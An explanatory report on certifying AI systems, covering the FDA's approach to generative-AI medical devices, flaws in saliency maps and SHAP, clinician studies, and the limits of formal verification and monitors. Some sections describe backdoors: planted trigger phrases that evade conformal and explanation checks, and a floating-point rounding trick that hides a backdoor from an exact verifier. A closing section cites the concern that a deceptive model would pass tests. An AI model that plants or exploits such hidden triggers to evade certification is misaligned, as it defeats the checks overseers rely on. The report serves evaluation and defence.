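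More ambitious products are on the way. The FDA has given breakthrough designation to several tools that draft radiology reports. This offers closer contact with the agency and faster review, but it isn't an authorisation. One of the tools is from Harrison.ai, which announced its designation in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). A separate pilot, TEMPO, lets some companies collect data from real patients without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

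In August 2026, the FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* asked for comments on how the agency should evaluate such devices. The paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal. It starts with a grid that grades risk on two dimensions. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes these as how far the software directs or takes action, and how serious it would be to rely on a wrong output. Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, even if the software adds "talk to your doctor".

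A language model can receive far too many different inputs for anyone to test them all. The FDA points out that doctors don't face every possible case before they qualify either, and it suggests a similar "competency-based" assessment. The maker would first run the device through large automated tests, which could cover:

- safety, such as recognising emergencies, staying within its intended scope and admitting uncertainty
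- clinical skill, such as asking the right questions and calculating doses
- consistency across repeated runs, different wordings and groups of patients
- for devices that act on their own, planning and stopping for human approval

The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The options range from replaying old cases, through running the device in a hospital without showing anyone its outputs, to a randomised trial. The FDA would assess the finished device, not the language model alone.

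Innolitics lists ten elements that the automated tests could cover. The list includes neither formal proofs nor the device's ability to explain how it reached an answer. The elements closest to explanation are whether the device's confidence is justified and whether it communicates clearly. The discussion paper therefore relies mostly on measured reliability, as the 2025 draft does for other AI devices.

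In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) regards the proposal as essentially ordinary verification and validation, with sample size as the hard part. Measuring the device's performance will be difficult because two good doctors may write different advice for the same patient, whereas an X-ray either shows pneumonia or doesn't. The FDA suggests comparing the device's answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with what a median clinician would do. It would also let another language model grade them, if that model were suitably qualified and independent of both the device's maker and the underlying model's developer.

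The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells its services to device makers, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before sale tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the focus on monitoring but told MedTech Dive that current standards are looser than they should be.

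One of the FDA's options for monitoring is to have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations. Suppose a device gives 100,000 answers, 10 of them dangerous, and clinicians review a random 1%. They have about a 90% chance of seeing none of the dangerous ones. Reviewing a sample works well for common mistakes, but to find rare ones the maker would need targeted checks or reports from patients and doctors, and by then the answers have already reached patients.

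A device maker may not control the language model its device uses. If a cloud provider updated the model after testing, patients would no longer be using the device that was tested. The FDA has asked how makers could detect and respond to such changes, for example through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files on their models' architecture, training data and known failures. Device makers could refer to these files with permission, but would still have to show that their own product was safe and effective.

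The FDA received more than 500 comments offering competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The agency's priority list for fiscal 2027 includes draft guidance on generative AI. For now, the FDA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots as devices, even though many people ask them for medical advice.

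## Whether explanations are accurate and help people judge

The FDA, EASA and the AI Act all give explanations a role, but none sets a minimum accuracy for them. A certifier who relies on an explanation needs to know whether it describes what the model does and whether people who see it make better decisions.

### Saliency maps that ignore the model

One way to test an explanation method is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did this to image classifiers in two ways. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, until nothing it had learned was left. The second trained a new network on shuffled labels. That network memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. If a saliency map describes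 what a network has learned, it should change a great deal in both tests.

Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. Plain gradients, the simple method applied earlier to the toy network, passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which highlights broader regions. Some other methods had mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible in their maps after the team had randomised many layers, even though the pattern of positive and negative pixels no longer resembled the original. An inspector judging by eye would probably have accepted those maps. The team also found that an edge detector, which traces outlines without any trained model, produces very similar pictures.

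*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results depend on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed too. So a method that fails the original test may still be useful on some tasks. Passing is also weak evidence, because it shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. A map for the X-ray classifier could pass both tests and still highlight the wrong part of the lung.

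### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

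The data scientists mostly ignored the exact credit given to each input, which 24 of them considered impossible to compare across methods. They looked instead at which five or ten inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these habits. The simplest is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common, so two top-five lists with three shared inputs score 0.6. The researchers compared six explanation methods across four datasets and eight models and found that they often disagreed. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

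Two methods that disagree may both be correct, because they may answer different questions, as the two baselines did for the toy network. But a certifier who receives one list may not know which question the company chose to answer, and Bordt and colleagues warn that a company can choose the one that suits it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement doesn't show that the explanations are accurate.

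### What a credit implies about the model

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether small changes in x2 affect the toy network's score at (0.6, 0.4). The score is 0.5 whether x2 is 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, so they don't. Yet SHAP gives x2 a credit of −0.45 when the baseline is (0, 1). When the baseline is (0, 0), the credit is 0, which is right for small changes but misleading for large ones, since raising x2 to 1 would raise the score to 0.9.

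Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. Their theorem covers any attribution method with two properties:

- completeness, meaning that the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline
- linearity, meaning that if the model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each input's credit depends only on its own function

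SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties. An inspector who sees only the credits these methods assign can't be sure of doing better than random guessing about whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the model responds to that input at all.

The proof relies on the fact that a large network can behave one way near the input in question and another way further off, where the baseline lies. Changing the distant part changes the credits without affecting the behaviour nearby. A model whose output rises near the input can therefore have the same credits as one whose output falls. Any rule that uses only the credits to infer whether the output rises or falls must give each answer with the same probability for both models. If it is right about the first with probability q, it is right about the second with probability 1 − q, so it does no better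 than tossing a weighted coin.

This is a worst-case result. Attributions are reliable for linear models and may be informative for a particular network, but the inspector can't tell whether they are from the credits alone. Bilodeau and colleagues also found average-case failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a similar impossibility for much simpler functions, where one group of correlated inputs is enough to cause it. To address this, it credits groups of inputs instead of single ones.

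Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the input many times and recording the outputs. To find out whether an X-ray classifier relies on the word "portable", a tester could add the word to several hundred images, remove it from others and count how often the finding changes. This gives a measured rate, the kind of evidence that critics of explanations prefer. But the tester first has to suspect that the word matters, and a saliency map may raise that suspicion.

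### Whether clinicians decide better

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study of biased AI advice in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians saw predictions from an ordinary AI model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. About half also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

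| AI advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points, to about 76% | +4.4 points, to about 77% |
| Biased model | −11.3 points, to about 62% | −9.1 points, to about 64% |

The explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the improvement could be chance. The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit, but even at the top of that interval, clinicians with biased advice and an explanation would have done worse than clinicians with no AI.

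A 2024 study in *Radiology* by Drew Prinster and colleagues compared two types of explanation among 220 physicians who read chest X-rays with AI advice. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time when the relevant area was highlighted and 85.3% when they saw a comparison with other cases. When the advice was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, so highlighting did little to protect physicians from bad advice.

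Julian Senoner and colleagues (2024) found a clearer benefit. They gave factory workers inspecting electronic products, and radiologists looking for lung lesions, an AI score either alone or with a heatmap. The heatmap improved performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and 4.7 among the radiologists. It may have helped because it showed people where to look, and they could then check the spot themselves. A heatmap can't do the same for a prediction about which patients will die, because the doctor has no spot to check.

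Pooled results are less encouraging. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people did better with AI predictions and explanations than with no AI, but no better than with the predictions alone. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together.

In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This weakens Rudin's case for readable models as an aid to daily decisions, but it matters less for certification, because an engineer looking for another rule like the asthma one can spend weeks studying a model.

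### What certification experts expect

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts in German-speaking countries who knew both fields. The experts disagreed about how much explanations can contribute. Some expected them to play a minor part, because performance thresholds already exist and because explanations of complex models are neither robust nor complete. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, wanted to include them as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. They said that explanations had helped them find errors early, and that certification is meant to prevent defects.

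Almost all of the experts agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies. Many used SHAP because it is free and easy to run, but doubted its reliability. The sample is small and came from the researchers' own contacts, so it is better evidence of which arguments experts make than of how many hold each view.

Two of the experts raised a problem specific to certification. Assessors check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, but they assume the evidence is true. A manufacturer could unknowingly submit a false explanation. Either the manufacturer would have to guarantee that the explanation is correct, which is hardly possible with current methods, or the assessor would need enough expertise to examine how the manufacturer produced it. In a later summary in *AI Certification*, Fresz, Brajovic and Huber conclude that certification will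 rely mainly on examining the development process, with explanations and formal verification as aids.

### Matching explanations to road-vehicle standards

The experts also wanted guidance on when to use each explanation method. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) try to provide it for self-driving cars in *Output Type Before Quality*. They drew 19 criteria from three road-vehicle standards and a British guidance document, then asked whether each type of explanation could meet them in principle.

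ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles, describes how a triggering condition activates a fault, which causes an AI error that spreads through the system. One criterion therefore requires a directed path from an input condition to dangerous behaviour. A structural causal model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and equations for the size of each effect, contains such a path. SHAP doesn't provide one, however accurate it is, because it only ranks input features.

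| Type of explanation | Criteria met | Partly met | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasons the driving system gives in words | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM saliency map | 2 | 3 | 14 |

Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that only causal methods fit three of the seven stages of development and use: identifying hazards, managing data and investigating incidents. Other types of method do at least as well in the other four. SHAP, for example, is admissible for setting safety requirements and for verification.

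The ranking depends on how strictly one reads the standards. The team took "cause" to mean what would happen if someone changed a variable, and they acknowledge that a looser definition would admit more methods. They also did the scoring themselves. All of them work for NVIDIA, which supplied the data and the driving system for their trial.

The trial is more useful for judging accuracy, because a causal diagram with the wrong arrows would get the same marks as a correct one. The team degraded the images in 1,996 real driving clips in seven known ways, such as fog and excess brightness, so they knew the true cause of each change in the car's planned path. SHAP ranked the true cause among its top five inputs in 52.9% of the failures that did not show up in the system's own stated reasons. The causal model connected only three of the seven types of damage to the car's path, or four with a looser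 statistical threshold. Working back from later signals identified the root cause 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% achieved by always guessing the most common cause.

Simply comparing the car's path on clean and degraded images detected all seven. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct testing, and here it worked better than the only type of explanation that failed none of the criteria.

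### Explanations that carry a proof

One reply to these results is to prove that the explanation is true. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, present a tool called ViTaX that does this for a narrow kind of statement. The user names a dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h sign. ViTaX then:

1. ranks the pixels with a simple saliency map for the wrong sign
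2. takes a group from the top of the ranking and lets every pixel in it vary by up to ε, holding the rest of the image fixed
3. uses a verifier to check whether the wrong sign's score could catch up with the right one's
4. repeats this with larger or smaller groups until it finds the largest that passes

The result is a statement that even if all these pixels change by up to ε, the network will still score "stop" above "60 km/h".

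On the toy network, x1 ranks first because small changes in x2 have no effect at (0.6, 0.4). ViTaX would return both inputs with ε = 0.2, x1 alone with ε = 0.28, and neither with ε = 0.3. All three answers are correct. At 0.28, the alert persists under any change of up to ε in x1 alone, but not under all such changes in both inputs. At 0.2, x2 is included only because the alert persists when both inputs change, so the proof shows how robust the decision is but not why the network made it. The user must also choose ε, much as a SHAP user must choose a baseline.

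The guarantee covers one image, one group of pixels and one wrong answer. The network might still mistake the stop sign for a third sign. Wang and colleagues report a fidelity of 0.78 for ViTaX on traffic signs, against 0.57 for the best method without proofs and 0.10 for VeriX, an earlier tool with proofs. ViTaX took 47 seconds per image and VeriX about 26 minutes. The fidelity comparison favours ViTaX because the measure gives higher scores to pixels that push the network towards the chosen mistake, which is also how ViTaX ranks pixels.

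For larger networks, ViTaX uses a different verifier, CP-Star. The work Wang and colleagues cite for CP-Star describes a probabilistic analysis, so the results for these networks are probably statistical bounds, not proofs. They also have not tested whether people make better decisions with ViTaX's explanations.

### Whether certifying predictions is enough

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, offer a proof that certifiers leave a gap by measuring only predictions, which they might want to do if explanations are this unreliable.

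The argument applies to the toy network if we add a third input, x3, and subtract it from the score, so that the network computes m − x3. If x3 is 0 in every test case, the altered network gives exactly the same outputs as the original, so its accuracy, confidence and the coverage of its conformal prediction sets are identical. If x3 then becomes 1 in service, the score at (0.6, 0.4) drops from 0.5 to −0.5 and the alert disappears. No statistic calculated from the test inputs, labels and outputs can distinguish the two networks, but an inspector who calculates how sensitive the score is to each input will see that x3 matters.

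Shakhovska and colleagues call this a separation theorem. In their own demonstration, two models both scored 82% in testing, but activating the hidden input reduced the second model's score to 41%. The hidden input could be a sensor that gives no signal in normal conditions, or a phrase that someone planted in the training data. They conclude that a certifier without access to a model's internals can't rule out such failures before the model is used.

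The proof is valid, but it assumes a tester who only sees data where x3 is 0. A tester who can run the network could set x3 to 0.1 and see the score fall by 0.1 without inspecting the network's internals. EASA already asks for test cases from outside the operational design domain. Such probing is easy with three inputs, but nobody can test every possible phrase, so the theorem matters most when the trigger is a rare combination that nobody would think to try.

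Explanations can miss the same triggers. Suppose the altered network subtracts 2·ReLU(x3 − 0.5) instead. When x3 is 0, both the output and its sensitivity to x3 are the same as if x3 didn't exist. An inspector can see the problem only on inputs where x3 is above 0.5, and on those inputs the output is also wrong. The theorem avoids this difficulty by measuring sensitivity on reference inputs that vary in every coordinate. If the prediction tester could use those inputs too, much of the explanation's advantage would disappear.

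Exact verification is another alternative to test statistics, alongside explanations. Shakhovska and colleagues class certified robustness as evidence about predictions, and therefore as unable to detect the hidden input. But an exact solver works from the weights, and it would find the failure in both versions if the specification let x3 range from 0 to 1.

Their experiments also provide weaker support than the theorem. They trained a classifier to predict which Telegram messages people would forward widely, and planted a rare cue in some training messages. As they increased the share of marked messages, the rate at which the cue fooled the classifier rose from 28% to 88%, while conformal coverage stayed near 90%. Their measure of how much the explanation changed did rise, from 0.10 to 0.18, but they set the limit for a trustworthy explanation at 0.20, so the worst-affected classifier would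 still have passed. The measure also requires a clean model for comparison, which an outside assessor may not have.

In a repeat of the test on a small language model, the planted phrase worked at least 99% of the time. Coverage on clean text stayed between 88% and 90%, and the explanation check, which used only clean text, also missed the phrase.

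## Whether a proof covers the real hazard

An exact solver would find the hidden third input in the altered toy network only if someone had written a specification that lets that input vary. Every formal guarantee depends on a person who foresaw the danger and could express it as conditions on inputs and outputs. Tambon and colleagues discuss ISO/PAS 21448, a road-vehicle standard that covers hazards arising without any fault in the program. They conclude from it that an algorithm can work as its developers trained it to work and still not do what they intended. A proof about such an algorithm could be correct and still miss the hazard.

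### Pneumonia has no formula

Nobody can define pneumonia in terms of pixels, so a proof about the X-ray classifier usually concerns local robustness around an X-ray that a radiologist has labelled. The label replaces the missing definition, but only for images almost identical to the one the radiologist read.

A new scanner can change contrast, sharpness and printed markers at once, and can change pixels by much more than the small δ that a local robustness proof covers. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two American institutions. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those institutions and 0.815 on images from a third. Proving local robustness around every test image from the first two institutions would not have prevented that drop.

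Road signs show the same pattern. A network that Ladner and colleagues describe classified 96.5% of German signs correctly but only 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though the test included only sign types that both countries use. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the example of a sign on which someone had altered the digit 3. The alteration changes a few pixels a lot, so a specification that allows only small changes to each pixel doesn't cover it.

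### Five numbers that a pilot understands

Each input to the collision-avoidance networks is a physical quantity, so a pilot can read a specification and object to it. One example is the rule that the networks must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead.

The ten ACAS Xu properties together do not guarantee that the aircraft will not collide. Each concerns one piece of advice at one moment, while a collision results from a sequence of advice and movement. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed such sequences for an early prototype of the networks. They found encounters that ended in a collision, even under generous assumptions such as perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight. Researchers had by then been proving properties of these networks for five years. Those proofs were correct, but the properties did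 not cover whether the system prevents collisions, which is its purpose.

The five inputs also describe only one intruder. If two aircraft approach at once, a turn that avoids one may lead toward the other, and no property over those five numbers can express this conflict.

### Between the proof and the machine

A local proof covers only the neighbourhood checked. The proved square around (0.6, 0.4) fills 16% of the toy network's input space. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, each image has 3,072 values. If each value may change by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels, the proved region around one image fills only about 1 part in 10^5,543 of the input space. Most of that space is noise that no camera would record, but the next patient's X-ray will almost certainly also fall outside every checked region. The developer can only infer statistically that if proofs succeed for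 two-thirds of the test images, they would probably succeed for about two-thirds of new images from the same source.

Rounding can break a proof inside the region it covers. Most verifiers reason about real numbers, while chips keep a limited number of digits. Suppose someone alters the toy network by adding one billion inside the first ReLU and subtracting it again straight afterwards:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1,000,000,000)
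- m = (h1 − 1,000,000,000) + h2 − 0.2

Over real numbers, the score is 2·x1 − 0.7 throughout the proved square, so it is at least 0.1 and the alert always sounds. But a chip that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers can store values near one billion only in steps of 64, so it loses the x1 − x2 term and computes x1 + x2 − 0.7. At (0.4, 0.2) this score is −0.1, and the alert does not sound.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but an attacker could plant them. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues used rounding to hide a backdoor from an exact verifier.

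Smaller discrepancies seem to arise without an attacker. In a set of 50 queries about adaptive cruise control in the 2026 verification competition, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 34 and Vibecheck refuted 17. Those add up to 51, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least one query, yet neither lost points. This is probably because of a new rule that Ladner and colleagues explain. If a counterexample violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the judges accept it but don't count it against a rival's proof. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, which is closer to what a certifier needs.

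A correct network can also be part of a faulty system. Dolcetti and colleagues point out that a system is safe only if all its components and their interactions are safe, and that few verification methods cover the processing of data before it reaches the model. If tracking software delivers positions two seconds late, two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second are 4,000 feet nearer than the distance the network receives. The network's advice may be correct for that distance but too late for the actual encounter.

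Proofs about a moving system also need a model of how it moves. One competition test set concerns the stability of a small drone under a neural controller. Its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a second network trained to imitate them. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 80 queries, proving 68, but each proof is about the motion this second network predicts. Someone would have to bound the difference between that prediction and the real drone's motion before the proofs applied to the real drone.

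Customers may use a system outside its operational design domain. If a manufacturer proves that a drone is stable in winds of up to 10 metres per second and a customer flies it in gusts of 15, the proof is still valid but doesn't cover that flight.

### Why exact checking is hard

In their proof that verification is NP-complete, Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT puzzles into networks. Solving such a puzzle means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "a or not b or c", holds.

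To translate the puzzle, let each variable be a network input between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning true. The clause fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and a single ReLU can detect this:

ReLU(b − a − c)

The result is 1 when the clause fails and 0 for every other combination of true and false. Two more ReLUs per variable rule out values in between:

ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1)

This is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. All these expressions can be 0 at once if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that could check this quickly on every network could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Verification is no harder than 3-SAT, because anyone can check a proposed violation quickly. The translation needs only one layer of ReLUs, so keeping networks shallow doesn't avoid the difficulty.

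NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The 2026 competition included 100 such puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all. Networks trained for a purpose can be easier or harder than these, so finding the practical limits requires experiments.

### How far the tools have got

The table shows the results of alpha-beta-CROWN, the overall winner, on some of the competition's larger or harder image tasks.

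| Task | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers, under 80,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road-sign networks, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

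VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, was the largest network in the competition. In some queries about it only a single pixel could change, and in others all 150,528 input values could. Parameter count is evidently a poor guide to difficulty, since the tool settled every query about VGG16 but failed to settle more than a third of those about the tiny transformers, which contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

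These queries are harder than typical ones. The contributors removed easy queries from the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets, and chose most of those in the last row because alpha-beta-CROWN had taken at least 100 seconds on them or had failed. They drew that last set from 60,000 queries. When they ran alpha-beta-CROWN on all 60,000, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, about 5% remained unsettled.

In the transformer set, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, although it came tenth overall and the winner managed 123. The judges penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the contributors had already removed nearly all the queries for which they could find one. Without written proofs, nobody can tell from the score whether ACT outperformed the winner or reported false proofs.

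### The accuracy that proofs cost

Developers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. Certified training adds a penalty whenever a cheap method, usually interval bounds, fails to prove that the network is robust around a training image. One leading version, MTL-IBP, minimises

α · (verified loss) + (1 − α) · (adversarial loss)

The verified loss is calculated from the worst outputs the interval bounds allow, and the adversarial loss from the worst input a search can find. Raising α generally yields more proofs but lowers accuracy. Interval bounds are loose, as the toy network showed, so this training favours networks on which the bounds are tight over others that would classify better.

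A different method builds the guarantee into the network's design. If no change to the input can move the score by more than K times the size of the change, then a score of m can't reach 0 within a distance of m/K. In the toy network, each of the two layers of weights stretches distances by at most √2, and ReLUs never stretch them, so K = 2. At (0.6, 0.4) the score is 0.5, which guarantees the alert for every input within a straight-line distance of 0.25. The nearest input where the score reaches 0 is about 0.255 away.

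Multiplying the layers' stretching factors gives a uselessly large K for most big networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by using only layers that never stretch distances, so K stays at 1. Because this method requires no search, it could certify networks with up to 2 billion parameters, far larger than any in the competition.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly under every allowed change. The first two rows below come from Ladner and colleagues and the rest from Hu and colleagues. ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

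| Images | Allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 to every value | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 to every value | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | straight-line distance of 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | straight-line distance of 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | straight-line distance of 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Classifiers trained without these constraints exceeded 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet years ago. The two kinds of allowed change aren't comparable. Within a straight-line distance of 36/255, one value in a CIFAR-10 image can change by 36 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values can change by about 0.65 of a level each, so brightening the whole image by one level exceeds the limit.

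Some published figures are also too high. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that researchers commonly tune training settings on the same images they use for the final test. When the team tuned on separate images, every method did worse. They also found that progress at the larger change of 8/255 has stalled, and that the oldest method they tested is still competitive.

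Randomized smoothing scales better than exact methods, but no single noise level suits both small and large distances. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one smoothed model to choose the noise level for each image and another to classify it. The guarantee covers only the distance within which both the noise level and the classification stay fixed. At a distance of 0.75 on CIFAR-10, the method improved on earlier methods of the same kind by a relative 20%, but needed about 60% more computation per image.

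Lower accuracy on unaltered X-rays means a hospital will miss more cases of pneumonia. That could be a reasonable trade-off where someone may tamper with the images, but it is a poor one if the main danger is a new scanner.

### Specifying physical changes

One reply is to specify the disturbance as it occurs in the world. Such a specification is closer to the hazard and easier to prove. Suppose engineers expect a fault to make both of the toy network's sensors read too high by the same amount b. Starting from (0.6, 0.4), the score is 0.5 + 2b, so the alert holds for every b up to 0.4, where the first reading reaches its maximum. A proof for the whole square of size 0.4 would fail, because the square also contains readings that are too low.

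For images, engineers can do the same with rotation, brightness or camera movement. Each has only one or two unknowns, although it may change every pixel. The competition includes a set of indoor photographs with camera-movement specifications, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 93 of the set's 100 queries and refuted 6. But the movements are minute, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or 0.00025 degrees of rotation, which is less than a robot's camera moves when its motor vibrates.

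Smoothing has covered larger changes. In 2021, Linyi Li and colleagues used it to guarantee statistically that 30.4% of ImageNet test images would keep their correct label under any rotation of up to 30 degrees.

When no formula describes a change to an input, researchers can train a generative network to produce it. In one competition benchmark, such a network slants handwritten digits. Several tools settled all 72 queries, proving 64. These proofs cover only the slants that the generator can produce, which may differ from those in people's handwriting.

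Someone could train a generator on images from a new X-ray machine, but once they had collected those images, they could test the classifier on them directly. The generator might still help by producing combinations missing from the collection, but nobody could prove that it produced every image the machine might take.

### Proving a smaller part

Engineers can also divide a system so that the difficult proof concerns only one piece. One example in the competition is a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Its designers described the network's behaviour with simple linear formulas, each with a margin for error, and the verifiers had to check that the real output always stays within the margin. Nine tools settled all 60 queries, proving 59. Where the check succeeds, engineers can use the formulas instead of the network to study the aircraft's path.

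The proof is weakest in its model of the camera. In the verified model, a generative network produces the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for variations in the scene. Two numbers are unlikely to capture rain on the lens, a repainted line and a low sun.

Another set of queries comes closer to a proof about a whole system. Each combines a controller, the equations of motion and a safety condition that must hold throughout a bounded state space. The best tools settled all 12, proving six and refuting six. These systems have only two to six state variables, so the method suits collision avoidance much better than X-ray analysis.

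For text, the same idea works only on the last stage of the system. Two small filters in the competition sort sentences into two classes after a separate language model has turned each sentence into 30 numbers. The best tools settled all 1,080 queries about the filters, proving 418 and refuting 662. The proofs cover ranges of those 30 numbers, and a new wording with the same meaning may fall outside them.

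### Proving the monitor

If the network is too complex to specify, engineers can prove that a monitor and its fallback keep the system safe whatever the network does. For the drone that must not cross a boundary, the 70 metres calculated earlier came from its speed v, reaction time t and braking rate a:

v·t + v² / 2a

The formula does not involve the network, but it still assumes a braking rate. If a tailwind reduces that rate from 4 metres per second squared to 3, the drone needs about 87 metres to stop and overshoots the boundary by 17 metres. The specification gap has moved from the network to the physics, where engineers at least know which quantities to measure.

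VeriPhy, a tool that Rose Bohrer and colleagues presented in 2018, addresses several of these gaps together. It starts from a proved model of a physical system and generates machine code for a controller and its monitors. A chain of computer-checked proofs covers the steps from model to machine code, including the difference between real numbers and the chip's arithmetic. The monitors also check during operation whether the surroundings still behave as the model assumes. The team ran the generated code on a ground robot, which is good evidence that the method works for simple motion but falls far short of certifying an aircraft.

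A formally verified check on the type of machine would protect the X-ray classifier against images from the new scanner, provided the image files identify the machine correctly. It wouldn't help if a new group of patients, scanned on an approved machine, had pneumonia that looked different.

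## Which approach scales to general-purpose models

A check on the type of X-ray machine works because the classifier performs only one task. A general-purpose language model may draft a letter and later delete files from a company's server, so there is much less to check it against.

Doctors who read the pneumonia model recognised the asthma rule as dangerous because they knew what the model was for. An inspector who finds a pattern inside a language model has no such standard for telling good reasons from bad ones. A developer who wants a proof has no full specification to check the model against. A tester has no operational design domain to sample from, so it is unclear which population a measured failure rate describes. Monitors probably lose the least effectiveness on general-purpose models, because an agent (a model that acts through software tools) still has to issue commands, and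 simple code can block some of them.

### Looking inside the model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. A model that had learned to deceive people would behave well in tests, so Amodei thinks good behaviour is weak evidence of honesty. He compares relying on such tests to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. His alternative is an "MRI for AI", a scan of the model's internal workings that would have a high chance of revealing faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power.

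Researchers have made progress towards explaining how general-purpose models work. Most single neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated concepts, but a sparse autoencoder can find combinations of neurons that each correspond to a recognisable concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million of these "features" in Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers can also trace how features interact. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one model activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. Separately, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

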